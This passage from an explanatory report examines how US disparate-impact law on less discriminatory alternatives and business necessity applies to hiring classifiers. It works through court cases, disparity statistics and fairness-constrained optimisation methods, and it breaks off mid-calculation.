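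### How good the alternative must be

Congress's cutoff date of 4 June 1989 leaves out *Wards Cove* but keeps *Albemarle*, in which the Supreme Court required only that an alternative "also serve" the employer's legitimate interest. Lamber (1985), in *Alternatives to Challenged Employee Selection Criteria*, reported that most lower courts went further and made plaintiffs prove that an alternative served the employer's purposes equally well, though she found surprisingly few decisions that examined the evidence on alternatives closely. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), four justices wrote that cost and other burdens help determine whether an alternative is equally effective, but a majority did not adopt that language until *Wards Cove*.

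The date therefore removes *Wards Cove* as an authority on alternatives, but the idea of equal effectiveness survives because it predates that case. Since 1991 some courts have used slightly softer wording. In *Allen v. City of Chicago* (2003), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, asked for a "substantially equally valid" alternative, which seems to allow a small loss of performance.

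A small loss can matter a great deal. The warehouse's model fills its 78 places with 48 men and 30 women. Suppose the warehouse instead drew 78 names by lot from all 120 applicants with forklift certificates, whether or not they had a break in their work history. The draw would pick 39 men and 39 women on average, and the expected disparity would disappear. If applicants with and without an unbroken history meet the picking target at the rates in the warehouse's records, 90% and 84%, the share of lottery hires who meet it should be

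$$\frac{78 \times 0.90 + 42 \times 0.84}{120} \approx 0.879.$$

The model would give the warehouse about 70 workers who meet the target, and the lottery between 68 and 69.

If "equally effective" is read literally, the lottery fails the test, because it leaves the employer with one or two fewer good workers. Under "substantially equally valid", a judge could rule for either side. Under the wording of *Albemarle* alone, the plaintiff has a respectable argument that a hiring method with an 88% success rate also serves the warehouse's legitimate interest.

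The same ambiguity affects the loss allowance in the optimisation. An allowance above zero means the employer accepts a slightly worse model to reduce disparity. An employer may choose to do that, but on the strict reading no plaintiff could demand it.

Courts have long weighed cost against plaintiffs who propose an alternative. In *Clady v. County of Los Angeles* (1985), firefighter applicants proposed returning to an earlier hiring procedure, but the appeals court accepted the new procedure's lower cost as a legitimate need of the county. In a 2006 case against Mississippi Power & Light, workers challenged a test's cutoff score of 180 and argued for 150. The company won partly because it had specific estimates of how much the higher cutoff saved.

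Cost should be less of an obstacle when the alternative is another version of the same software. Retraining a model on records the employer already holds is usually cheap compared with redesigning a firefighters' exam. Cost would be more of an obstacle for a short trial of order picking, since someone has to supervise every applicant who takes it.

### How plaintiffs have fared

King and Wang, who practise at Littler, a law firm that represents employers, published a review of the cases in 2023. They found forty to fifty in which plaintiffs tried to prove a less discriminatory alternative, and "none we can find in which the plaintiff ultimately prevailed." They conclude that Congress gave the job of finding alternatives to people who lack the data, money and expertise to do it.

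Many plaintiffs suggested alternatives but offered little to support them. In *Gillespie v. Wisconsin* (1985), applicants for state personnel jobs said that the state could have used a multiple-choice exam or shorter essay questions, but offered no data on either. The Chicago Teachers Union proposed several ways to avoid layoffs based on falling enrolment, and lost in 2021 because it hadn't explained how any of them would work.

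Other plaintiffs proved only half of what they needed. Hispanic auditors in Los Angeles had an expert who said that people with Spanish surnames tended to do better in interviews than in written exams, but they couldn't show that interviews would meet the city's need to hire on merit. In Cleveland, women who had applied to be firefighters asked for a different scoring system. The highest-scoring woman ranked 334th and the city hired about forty people a year, so the appeals court doubted that rescoring would get any woman hired. In *Erdman*, the judge accepted that a different physical test might be less discriminatory, but gave reasons to doubt it would meet the fire department's needs, including the cost of training recruits who would later fail.

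A plaintiff challenging a classifier could in principle produce much better evidence than the teachers' union or the Wisconsin applicants had. An expert with the employer's training data could fit a second model and compare how well the two models predict and whom each selects from the same applicants. The data may be hard to get, because the employer or its vendor holds most of it.

### Jones v. City of Boston

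The plaintiffs in a Boston police case got further than most. From 1999 to 2006, the city's police department ran drug tests on the hair of thousands of officers, cadets and applicants. More than 99% of the white people and more than 98% of the Black people tested negative. Ten Black people who tested positive for cocaine sued, and swore they had not used it. Nine of them had lost a job or a job offer. Their experts testified that the test could not always distinguish drug use from contact with drugs in the surroundings, and that Black hair, especially after certain cosmetic treatments, was more likely to absorb the contamination.

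The First Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Massachusetts, had already found a disparate impact because the difference, though small, was statistically significant. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2016), it held that the city had proved business necessity. Nobody disputed the negative results, so the test reliably cleared nearly everyone, even if some of the few positives were wrong.

However, the judges sent the case back for trial on the third step. The officers proposed that the city keep the hair test but follow each positive result with a series of random urine tests, and discipline only people who failed one of those. The judges thought a jury could find that this would serve the department equally well, because it would clear everyone the hair test cleared as well as people it had wrongly flagged. The department already trusted random urine tests for officers who admitted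 drug use after a positive result. Those officers could return to work after a suspension and rehabilitation if they submitted to three years of testing. Since the department was willing to pay for those tests, a jury could also find no material difference in cost.

The judges rejected the city's argument that the officers needed a large new statistical study to prove that their alternative had less impact. They reasoned that if an employer hired by height and a plaintiff proposed tossing a coin instead, nobody would need a study to know that the coin was fairer to women. Likewise, if the urine tests cleared some Black officers whom the hair test had wrongly flagged, the disparity had to fall.

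The officers' alternative left the original screening tool in place and gave the people it rejected a second chance. The warehouse's model turns away 42 applicants who have certificates, 12 men and 30 women, because of a break in their work history. The warehouse could similarly offer them a picking trial before filling its places. A builder who compares only trained models would miss this option.

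The officers also had to show that the department refused their alternative, and the First Circuit found that word surprisingly difficult to interpret. If it meant that the employer knew the alternative would work with less disparate impact and rejected it anyway, the plaintiff would in effect have to prove intentional discrimination, which a disparate impact claim does not require. It was also unclear whether someone had to propose the specific alternative, or whether it was enough that the employer knew of it as an option and chose something else. Because neither side had argued the point, the judges followed the Seventh Circuit "by default (rather than by decision)" and asked whether the employer had an opportunity to adopt a viable alternative.

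The officers could point to only one such opportunity, a June 2003 affidavit in which their expert described the combined test. Only officers whom the department decided to discipline after receiving it could still win. King and Wang suggest a reading more favourable to plaintiffs. Because Congress wrote "refuses" in the present tense, an employer might still be refusing up to the judgment, so an alternative first proposed during the lawsuit could count. They also think Congress may have intended a continuing duty to use the least discriminatory alternative. Such a duty would make Zafar and colleagues' claim correct, but King and Wang cite no court that has recognised one.

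Under the Seventh Circuit's approach, an employer that has never looked for or heard of a less discriminatory model has probably not refused to adopt one. An employer that has looked is more exposed to liability, because training the same model with several loss allowances produces alternatives and a record of how each performed. In May 2023, the EEOC warned in technical assistance on algorithmic hiring tools that an employer could be liable for failing to adopt a less discriminatory algorithm that it had considered during development. The document was never binding, and the EEOC removed it from its website in January 2025.

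*Jones* went to trial in 2018, and the two sides then entered mediation, according to GBH (2023). The city paid $2.6 million to settle. Hudson Valley Press' *Multi-Million Dollar Settlement Announced* reports that the money went to three officers and a cadet, and that Boston had dropped the hair test in 2021. The law firm WilmerHale represented the four for free (WilmerHale, 2023). A settlement sets no precedent, so the meaning of "refuses" remains open.

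### The Justice Department's view of alternatives

In its June 2026 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel set a standard that few plaintiffs could meet. An alternative must achieve the employer's goals "just as well", taking account of cost and other burdens. If its cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable", the employer's assessment prevails. The Office reasons that an employer who rejects an alternative with no disadvantages probably wanted the disparity, whereas one who rejects a costlier or less effective alternative probably had an innocent reason. In its view, letting plaintiffs win on debatable evidence would introduce a stricter test of business necessity at the last step.

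The Boston officers would probably have lost under this standard. The First Circuit sent equal effectiveness to trial because it considered the question close, whereas the Office would decide a close question for the employer.

The legal support for the standard is mixed. For the requirement of equal effectiveness and cost, the Office of Legal Counsel cites *Wards Cove*, which was decided a day after Congress's cutoff, although *Wards Cove* was quoting four justices in the earlier *Watson* case. The rule about debatable evidence has less legal support, because the plaintiff only has to persuade the judge, and in most trials judges decide questions on which reasonable people disagree.

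In *Albemarle* (1975), the Supreme Court said that proof of a better alternative would be evidence that the employer's tests were a pretext for discrimination. Lamber argued in 1985 that the Court had never limited such proof to showing pretext. An alternative can also show that a practice is too weakly connected to the employer's goal, whatever the employer intended.

This standard is strict, but plaintiffs might find it easier to meet for software than for fitness tests. If a plaintiff could show two models with the same accuracy and running cost, one of them with much less disparity, the employer would struggle to name a disadvantage of switching. The employer would have to argue that the models only seemed equally accurate because of a fluke in the test data, or that choosing a model for its racial results is itself discrimination.

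### The proposed duty to search

*Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that such pairs of models almost always exist. Computer scientists call this model multiplicity. If many models predict equally well but differ in their disparity, part of the disparity in any one of them is an accident of how its developer built it. An accidental disparity looks very much like the "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers" that the Supreme Court condemned in *Griggs*. But developers who test only for performance are unlikely to find the less discriminatory versions.

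Black and colleagues therefore want the law to require firms to search for less discriminatory versions of their models. Developers already compare candidate models and hold the data, while a rejected applicant has neither the data nor the computing power. Under the proposal, an employer defending a model would have to show, as part of proving business necessity, that it made a reasonable search before using the model. They also want regulators to require searches directly. The proposal covers housing and credit as well as employment.

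If the search were moved to the second step, an employer that had never searched could lose even if the plaintiff had no better model to offer. A good argument for this change is that the defence requires "necessity", and it is strange to call a disparity necessary when a little more training might have removed it. The main argument against it is that Congress dealt with alternatives in a separate clause and put the burden of proving them on the plaintiff. The change would shift much of that burden to the employer.

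Black and colleagues call their proposal novel and say that no court had yet addressed it. One of them is Solon Barocas, whose 2016 article Zafar and colleagues cited for the "least possible" duty. If employers had already had that duty, Black and colleagues would have had little need to propose a weaker one in 2024.

Other papers have since started to treat the proposal as settled law. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) cites Black and colleagues for the statement that legal scholars "have established" an affirmative duty to search in many contexts. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) is more careful and leaves the burden with the plaintiff, but it defines an alternative as one the defendant "could find without undue hardship". That condition is not in Title VII, and it assumes that the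 defendant should be looking.

Some scholars would leave the burden on plaintiffs. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) argues that courts would find it expensive to check whether a firm had searched properly for a less discriminatory algorithm, especially if they couldn't trust the firm, while the cost of building a rival algorithm keeps falling. Class actions and contingency fees could pay for one, or a philanthropist could fund a model that many plaintiffs adapt. This might work where data on outcomes are easy to get. In hiring, employers mostly own the records that connect applicants' features to their later performance, so a rival developer would often need a court order before starting.

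King and Wang also want employers to lead the search. They recommend constraining a model during training so that women make up at least as large a share of the people it selects as they do of the current workforce. They aim for a model that is less discriminatory than the employer's existing procedure, not necessarily the least discriminatory one possible. They worry more that an employer who adopts such a model will face a claim of intentional discrimination from the people it disadvantages.

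Even a court that favoured such a duty would struggle to enforce "least possible", because the smallest achievable disparity depends on the inputs, kinds of model and amount of data the builder considers, and the builder could always try more. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) conclude in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that no purely quantitative definition is adequate and that the law has to rely on a standard of reasonableness. Because a firm cannot retrain its model forever, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) try to work out in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* when it has searched enough to show good faith.

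### What remains of the "least possible" claim

Federal employment law does not require an employer to use the least discriminatory option. Title VII forbids an employer to refuse an available alternative that a plaintiff has proved to be less discriminatory and about as good, and courts disagree only about how close to equally good it must be. The Uniform Guidelines come closer to requiring the least discriminatory option, but they call for only a reasonable investigation of alternatives, and the EEOC is withdrawing them. California has its own copy of the Guidelines, so employers there have a stronger reason to investigate.

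Black and colleagues proposed a weaker version of the claim that an employer must use the least discriminatory option, in which the employer must make a reasonable search for less discriminatory options. This version is still defensible as a proposal for changing the law.

The idea that an employer must use the least discriminatory option is most defensible as advice. If the search itself is lawful, an employer should look for models with less disparity, adopt one that predicts as well and costs no more, and record why it rejected the others. Plaintiffs' past defeats are a weak reason to skip the search, because most of those plaintiffs lost for lack of evidence, and one who obtains the training data may have plenty. Searching is risky for an employer that finds a better model and doesn't use it, because its records would then contain the alternative a plaintiff needs to show.

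The optimisation covers only part of the search for a less discriminatory option, because it considers only models of one kind, built from inputs the builder has chosen. A plaintiff may propose any practice that would meet the employer's need, including a picking trial or a second test for the people the model rejects. With a loss allowance above zero, though, the optimisation can give up more performance than a court would require.

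## Measuring the disparity a classifier causes

A builder has to measure a classifier's disparity before trying to reduce it or to show that one model has less of it than another. The calculation is short, but the result depends heavily on which decision the builder examines, whom they count as an applicant, and which groups they compare.

### Choosing the decision, the pool and the groups

The measurement should use the decision the employer makes with the score, at the cutoff it will use. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, their scores follow bell curves with the same spread, and men average 0.3 standard deviations higher. If everyone above the overall median advances, about 56% of men and 44% of women do, so the impact ratio is 0.79. If the employer interviews only about the top 5%, the rates are 6.7% and 3.6%, and the ratio is 0.54. For tools that output a score, New York City's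 audit rules compare the rates at which each group scores above the median. An employer that interviews only the top few percent could therefore publish a reassuring ratio and still have a large disparity in whom it interviews.

The natural pool for comparing selection rates is everyone the model scored for one job. Combining jobs can create a disparity that exists in neither job. Suppose the model selects half of the applicants for one job and a tenth for another, with equal rates for men and women in each. If 80 men and 20 women apply for the first job, and 20 men and 80 women for the second, the combined rates are 42% for men and 18% for women. Combining jobs can also hide a real disparity, which is a danger in a case like *Mobley*, where many employers use the same software. The pool should consist of people rather than applications, because someone who applies a hundred times would otherwise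 count as a hundred separate pieces of evidence.

Actual applicants are sometimes the wrong pool for measuring disparity. In *Dothard*, the Supreme Court accepted national height and weight figures partly because people who knew they were too short might never have applied. The Uniform Guidelines make a similar allowance when an employer's conduct has discouraged a group from applying. But if nobody disputes that a warehouse job requires a forklift certificate, a court may well count only the applicants who have one.

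The Guidelines compare each race or ethnic group with the one with the highest selection rate, and men with women. The Office of Legal Counsel stresses that white applicants and men can bring disparate impact claims too, so a builder should not assume which group a classifier will disadvantage. The Office also objects that categories such as "Asian" and "Hispanic" are overbroad. Narrower categories might reveal disparities that broad ones hide, but they leave fewer people in each group and make every rate less certain.

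### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

Suppose a model selects 180 of 600 men and 72 of 400 women. The selection rates are 30% and 18%, and the impact ratio is 0.18/0.30 = 0.60. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.80 is evidence of disparate impact, so this model fails. Del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes (2020), in *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning*, trace the rule to California's Fair Employment Practice Commission in 1971, seven years before it entered the federal Guidelines.

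Computer scientists use a general form, the p% rule. If $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the two groups' selection rates, a model satisfies the rule when

$$\frac{\min(q_0,q_1)}{\max(q_0,q_1)} \ge \frac{p}{100}.$$

Setting $p$ to 80 gives the four-fifths rule, while 100 requires equal selection rates, which is called statistical parity. The ratio is awkward to use in training because it changes only in jumps, when an applicant crosses the cutoff. Some methods therefore minimise the decision boundary covariance instead.

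Statistical parity is one of many fairness measures. Another is equality of odds, which requires the model to select the same share of people with good labels in each group, and the same share of people with bad labels. A model can meet that condition and still fail the four-fifths rule. Suppose half the men and 30% of the women have good labels, and the model selects 80% of people with good labels and 20% of the rest, whatever their sex. It selects 50% of men and 38% of women, a ratio of 0.76. Del Barrio and colleagues prove that statistical parity and equality of odds cannot both hold when the labels differ between groups and the predictions depend on the labels. The first step of a Title VII case concerns selection rates. Evidence that the model is equally accurate for men and women belongs in the business necessity defence, if anywhere.

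Federal agencies never treated the four-fifths rule as a legal definition of discrimination. *Select Issues*, the EEOC's since-withdrawn technical assistance on algorithmic hiring tools, described it as a rule of thumb for drawing an initial inference and warned that passing it might not be enough. It advised employers to ask software vendors whether they had relied on the rule or on a test of statistical significance. Courts are also cautious. The federal appeals court for Ohio and neighbouring states uses the rule as a starting point, but held in *Isabel v. City of Memphis* (2005) that passing it does not prove the absence of disparate impact.

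The ratio depends on whether the builder counts successes or failures. In the Boston hair-test case, about 99.7% of white people and 98.7% of Black people passed, a ratio of about 0.99, but the failure rate for Black people was more than four times as high. The difference in rates is one percentage point either way, but it can make a large relative gap look small. If an employer selects 2% of one group and 1% of another, the difference is also one point, although members of the first group are twice as likely to be selected. A builder should report both the ratio and the difference, along with the counts behind them.

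### Statistical significance

A ratio says nothing about how easily chance could have produced it. The usual test starts by supposing that both groups have the same underlying chance of selection, estimated by the overall rate $\bar q$, and computes

$$z = \frac{q_1-q_0}{\sqrt{\bar q(1-\bar q)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_0}\right)}},$$

where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of applicants in the two groups. The denominator is the standard deviation of the gap that chance alone would produce. A $z$ beyond 1.96 in either direction would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court used a looser version of this standard, treating gaps of more than two or three standard deviations as suspect.

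In the example with 1,000 applicants, the overall rate is 25.2%, the denominator is about 0.028, and $z$ is 0.12/0.028, or about 4.3. Chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 50,000.

Suppose a small employer selects 6 of 20 men and 2 of 10 women. The ratio is 0.67, which also fails the four-fifths rule, but $z$ is only about 0.6. If the employer had chosen eight applicants at random, two or fewer would have been women about 45% of the time. Giving one man's place to a woman would raise the women's rate to 30% and lower the men's to 25%, reversing the disparity. The agencies gave a similar example in their 1979 questions and answers on the Guidelines, of an employer that hired 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants. They concluded that the difference was too small to count as disparate impact without other evidence. For samples this small, calculating the exact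 probability, as in the random selection above, is more reliable than using the $z$ formula.

Large samples cause the opposite problem. With 20,000 applicants in each group, selection rates of 30% and 29% give a $z$ of about 2.2, so the gap is statistically significant even though the impact ratio is 0.97. A company that screens applicants for many employers can easily have that many applicants.

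### Whether a small disparity counts

Courts disagree about whether a real but small disparity is enough for a plaintiff to win the first step. The First Circuit accepted a gap of one percentage point in the Boston case. In *Frazier v. Garrison I.S.D.* (1993), a case against a Texas school district, another appeals court dismissed a gap of 4.5 points as trivial.

Judges often discuss this as "practical significance". *Disparate Statistics*, a 2017 law journal note by Tobia, finds that they use the phrase in two senses. Sometimes they mean how strong the statistical evidence is that a disparity exists in the real world, which is always relevant. At other times they mean how large the disparity is. Tobia cites a count in which six federal appeals courts consider practical significance at the first step, three reject it, and three have no clear precedent. The six include the Ninth Circuit, which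 covers California, where *Mobley* is under way. Tobia suspects that the courts disagree less than the count implies, because some of the six may have been asking only about the strength of the evidence.

Tobia argues that no disparity is too small to count at the first step, and that courts should consider the size of effects when the employer defends the practice as job related. The statute supports this reading, since it sets no minimum disparity, but with enough applicants, employers would have to justify almost any model in court. A builder cannot rely on either view and should be ready to justify any statistically significant disparity.

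### Intermediate cutoffs and final hires

Many employers use a classifier only to decide who gets an interview. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the classifier's own disparity matters even if the final hires are balanced. Connecticut gave a written test to state employees seeking permanent promotion to supervisor. About 54% of Black candidates passed, compared with almost 80% of white candidates, a ratio of 0.68. The state then favoured Black candidates among those who passed, and promoted 23% of all the Black candidates and 13.5% of all the white ones.

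The state argued that its "bottom line" was fair. The Court held, by five votes to four, that this was no defence, because Title VII protects each individual's opportunity to compete. The Black candidates who failed the test had lost that opportunity, and promoting other Black candidates did not restore it.

Under the more lenient Guidelines, federal agencies generally don't examine the separate steps when the whole process has no disparate impact. This policy only governs which cases the agencies pursue, so it doesn't protect an employer from a private suit. The EEOC's technical assistance followed *Teal* in its worked example. An algorithm scored applicants' personality tests, after which 48 of 80 white applicants and 12 of 40 Black applicants advanced to the next round, and the agency computed the ratio of the two selection rates, 0.50, at that step. A builder should compute this ratio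 at every cutoff the model controls, then compute the rates for final hires separately.

### Combined groups

A model can pass the four-fifths rule for race and for sex separately and still fail it for Black women.

| Group | Selected out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Black women | 24 |
| Black men | 36 |
| White women | 36 |
| White men | 36 |

The model selects 30% of Black applicants and 36% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.83. It also selects 30% of women and 36% of men. But it selects Black women at only 0.67 times the rate of Black men, white women or white men.

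In their 1979 questions and answers, the agencies told employers they did not have to compare subgroups defined by both race and sex, because a neutral procedure without disparate impact by race or by sex was unlikely to have one against a combination of the two. That assumption may have been reasonable for a single written test, but it is a poor one for a classifier that can give weight to combinations of features. By 2023, the EEOC was applying the disparate impact rules to combinations such as Asian women, and New York City's audits must report results for such groups.

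Disparities are harder to detect in smaller groups. In this example, the gap between Black women and white men gives a $z$ of about 1.9, just short of the usual standard. Checking many combinations also produces false alarms. If the model has no disparity, an average of one in twenty comparisons will still look significant at the 5% level. A builder who finds a single significant result should check it on new data before dismissing it or redesigning the model around it.

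### Testing on people the model has not seen

A model trained to keep disparity low may do so partly by relying on chance patterns in its training records, such as a feature that happened to be common among the women in the sample. The impact ratio on the training data will then look better than the ratio for new applicants.

The remedy is to set aside some records before training and compute the selection rates on those. Suppose a model has a ratio of 0.85 on its training data. On 200 men and 200 women whom the builder held out, it selects 60 men and 42 women, so the ratio is 0.70. That is a warning, but 400 people are still few enough for luck to matter. A 95% confidence interval shows how much. For an impact ratio $R = q_0/q_1$, where group 0 has the lower rate, an approximate interval comes from computing

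$$\ln R \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1-q_0}{n_0q_0}+\frac{1-q_1}{n_1q_1}}$$

and converting both ends back with the exponential function. Here the interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.99, so the true ratio could be well below four-fifths or comfortably above it. With ten times as many people and the same rates, it would run from 0.63 to 0.78, and the builder could be fairly sure that the model fails the rule.

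The same calculation puts the earlier examples in perspective:

| Example | Impact ratio | z | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 of 600 and 72 of 400 | 0.60 | 4.3 | 0.47 to 0.76 |
| 6 of 20 and 2 of 10 | 0.67 | 0.6 | 0.16 to 2.7 |
| Warehouse: 48 of 100 and 30 of 100 | 0.63 | 2.6 | 0.44 to 0.90 |

The warehouse's disparity is statistically significant, but its data do not settle whether the underlying ratio is below 0.80. The formula gives only a rough interval for the small employer, but that interval is so wide that the employer's data do not settle the question either.

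Disparity is easier to measure than accuracy in one respect, because selection rates do not require labels. A builder can score past applicants whom the employer rejected, even though nobody knows how well they would have done the job. The held-out records should include these rejected applicants, since a test on current employees leaves out most of the people the model will score.

Held-out data stop being a fair test once the builder has used them to choose a model. If a builder tries fifty models and keeps the one with the best held-out ratio, some of its advantage is probably luck, so the final model needs to be tested on fresh records. Even then, the mathematical guarantees assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones, as del Barrio and colleagues note. A new advertisement or a layoff at a nearby plant can change who applies, so the employer needs to recompute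 the rates after launch, using the actual applicants and cutoff.

### When race and sex are missing from the data

These calculations all require knowing which group each applicant belongs to. Employers usually collect this information on a voluntary form, which they should keep from the people and the model making the decision. Many applicants don't fill it in, and they may differ from those who do.

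Suppose 400 men and 400 women disclose their sex, and the model selects 120 of the men and 96 of the women, so the ratio of their selection rates is 0.80. Another 200 people decline to disclose, and the model selects 50 of them. If those 50 were all men and the other 150 were all women, the true ratio would be 0.46. If the 50 were all women and the other 150 were all men, men would have the lower rate, and the ratio would be 0.67. Neither extreme is likely, but a builder who drops the 200 from the analysis assumes that they resemble the 800 who disclosed.

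Analysts can instead estimate race from names and addresses. A common method starts with the racial makeup of people with the applicant's surname and adjusts it for the racial makeup of the applicant's neighbourhood. The result is probabilities, such as 70% Black and 25% white. The method works badly for surnames that are common in more than one group, such as Williams, which is about equally common among Black and white Americans. Analysts can estimate sex from first names in a similar way, but this also works badly for names that both sexes use.

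These errors tend to make disparities look smaller. In the example with rates of 30% and 18%, suppose the method assigns a fifth of each group to the other group, regardless of whom the model selected. The apparent rates become 28.3% and 21.3%, and the ratio rises from 0.60 to 0.75. If the errors are related to selection, they can instead make the disparity look larger. This could easily happen when the address used to guess an applicant's race also reflects income or schooling that affects the score. Where possible, a builder should check the estimates against applicants who disclosed their race.

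The federal government is also moving to collect less demographic data. On 21 July 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual EEO-1 report, in which larger employers count their workers by sex, race and job category. The reports typically cover more than 50 million employees at 73,000 employers (ABC News, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*, 2026). The agency argued that the data are unnecessary for enforcing discrimination law and might encourage employers to discriminate (Greene, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, 2026). Civil rights groups replied that the agency would lose a critical tool for finding patterns of discrimination. According to Seyfarth, the vote only began the rulemaking process. There was no sign of a final rule by early December.

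Ending the reports would make little direct difference to someone testing a classifier. The reports give a rough picture of an industry's workforce, but they don't provide selection rates because they count employees, not applicants. The EEOC's separate plan to drop the record-keeping rules in the Uniform Guidelines matters more, because those rules require employers to keep records that let selection procedures be analysed by race, sex and ethnicity. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) advises employers to keep collecting and analysing the data under attorney-client privilege.

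## Choosing how to express business necessity mathematically

To train a classifier to reflect the business necessity defence, a builder has to turn the defence into a condition that a computer can check. Researchers have proposed four main ways to do this: limit the disparity, require a minimum level of performance, set how much performance can be given up for a given reduction in disparity, or allow disparity only through named job-related factors. Each captures a different part of Title VII, and the choice between them sometimes changes which model an employer should use.

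### Limiting the disparity

An employer that wants to pass the four-fifths rule can look for the best-performing model whose disparity stays under a limit. Zafar and colleagues write this as

$$\min_\theta\; L(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |C(\theta)|\le c,\qquad C(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(z_i-\bar z)\,s_i,$$

where $L(\theta)$ is the loss, $s_i$ is person $i$'s score, $z_i$ is 1 for one group and 0 for the other, and $\bar z$ is the average of the $z_i$. $C(\theta)$ is the decision boundary covariance. It is proportional to the difference between the two groups' average scores, so it is zero when those averages are equal. Because it only stands in for the impact ratio, a builder has to try several values of $c$ to find one that gives a ratio of 0.80.

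This approach suits an employer that has chosen a target, but Title VII doesn't set one. The limit also doesn't account for job relatedness, since performance may fall as far as necessary to meet it. And if the unconstrained classifier already meets the limit, the method changes nothing, even when another model predicts almost as well with much less disparity.

A limit can also equalise two groups without helping either. Zafar and colleagues trained models to predict which of 41,188 bank clients would subscribe to a term deposit, with clients aged 25 to 60 as the protected group. The models reduced the disparity only by rejecting younger and older clients whom the unconstrained classifier had selected, because this reduced accuracy less than selecting more people from the protected group. A hiring model could similarly reduce the disparity by selecting fewer men without selecting more women.

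### Setting a performance floor

Zafar and colleagues' version of the business necessity defence swaps the goal and the constraint:

$$\min_\theta\; |C(\theta)|\quad\text{subject to}\quad L(\theta)\le(1+\gamma)\,L(\theta^*).$$

Here $\theta^*$ stands for the weights of the unconstrained classifier and $\gamma$ is the loss allowance. If the unconstrained classifier has a loss of 0.50 and $\gamma$ is 0.04, the loss may rise to 0.52.

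Of the four approaches, this one most closely matches the last two steps of a Title VII case. The floor represents what the employer needs, and the minimisation represents the search for an alternative that meets that need with less disparity. The search continues even after the model passes the four-fifths rule.

Zafar and colleagues suggest that setting $\gamma$ to zero gives the fairest model with no loss of accuracy. For logistic regression, this usually leaves the model unchanged, because only one set of weights gives the lowest loss and the unconstrained classifier already uses it. In *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), people working on fair lending describe similarly strict lenders that allow no drop in performance when they search for alternatives, a rule that gets in the way of preventing discrimination. Such a lender might still find a better model of a different kind, but it rules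 out in advance any model that performs even slightly worse.

The floor is also set relative to the unconstrained classifier. Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Consider the Alternatives*, object that this assumes the employer should stay close to the most accurate model. If the labels are so biased that every accurate model is unfair, the employer has little reason to stay close to it.

### The trade-off curve

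Every model a builder could train has a disparity and a loss, so we can plot it as a point, with disparity on the horizontal axis and loss on the vertical axis. The trade-off curve joins the models whose disparity can't be reduced without increasing their loss. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* maps a Title VII case onto this plot. The plaintiff first proves how much disparity the employer's model has, and the employer then defends the model's level of loss. To prove a less discriminatory alternative, the plaintiff needs a model with less disparity and no more loss. If the employer's model is on the curve, the plaintiff won't find one among the models plotted.

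A disparity limit and a performance floor can each produce any model on a well-behaved curve, given the right setting. So can a penalty, which combines the two quantities:

$$\min_\theta\; L(\theta)+\lambda\,|C(\theta)|.$$

The number $\lambda$ is the largest increase in loss that a builder accepts for each unit of disparity removed. Zafar and colleagues note that a builder can rewrite their disparity limit in this form.

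Suppose that, for a job at a depot, the lowest loss a model can achieve with disparity $d$ is $0.50+2(0.20-d)^2$, for $d$ between 0 and 0.20. The unconstrained classifier has a disparity of 0.20 and a loss of 0.50. A disparity limit of 0.10, a loss allowance of 4% and a penalty with $\lambda=0.4$ all give the same model. The employer then uses those settings for an office job, where the same reduction in disparity raises the loss four times as much, so the lowest loss is $0.50+8(0.20-d)^2$.

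| Setting | Depot: disparity | Depot: loss | Office: disparity | Office: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit, $c=0.10$ | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| Floor, $\gamma=0.04$ | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| Penalty, $\lambda=0.4$ | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.175 | 0.505 |

For the office job, the limit holds disparity at 0.10 and lets the loss rise by 16%. A plaintiff could hardly argue that such a model was equally effective, so Title VII would be unlikely to require it. The floor holds the loss at 0.52 and removes as much disparity as that allows. The penalty reduces disparity until any further reduction would raise the loss by more than a set amount per unit of disparity removed.

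The penalty, the limit and the floor can trace the same curve only if it is convex, meaning that each further cut in disparity reduces predictive performance by at least as much as the last. Logistic regression with the covariance measure guarantees a convex curve. More complicated models can produce curves with sections that aren't convex. A penalty misses the models in those sections, but a limit or a floor can still find them.

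### Fixing an exchange rate

Rothblum and Yona propose rejecting a model if another one is much fairer and only slightly less accurate. They call this disqualification. They measure unfairness among people with good labels, as the gap $D$ between the average scores of the two groups. When accuracy is measured by squared error, a rival $h'$ disqualifies a model $h$ if

$$D(h)-D(h')>\sqrt{\frac{2\kappa}{\eta}\,\max\{L(h')-L(h),\,0\}}.$$

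The left side is the gain in fairness, and the right side is the loss of accuracy, converted into units of fairness at the exchange rate $\kappa$ (Rothblum and Yona write it as $\gamma$). A higher $\kappa$ gives more weight to accuracy. $\eta$ is the share of all the people in the data who are women with good labels or the share who are men with good labels, whichever is smaller.

When $\kappa=0$, any fairer alternative disqualifies the model. When $\kappa$ is infinite, only a fairer alternative that is at least as accurate disqualifies the model, which resembles a strict reading of "equally effective".

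Rothblum and Yona illustrate this with the Adult dataset, in which models predict whether people have high incomes. A standard model has a squared error of 0.149, and men with good labels score 0.11 higher on average than women with good labels. A fairer model has an error of 0.150 and a gap of 0.051. The gain in fairness is 0.059, and $\eta$ is about 0.03, so the fairer model disqualifies the standard one if

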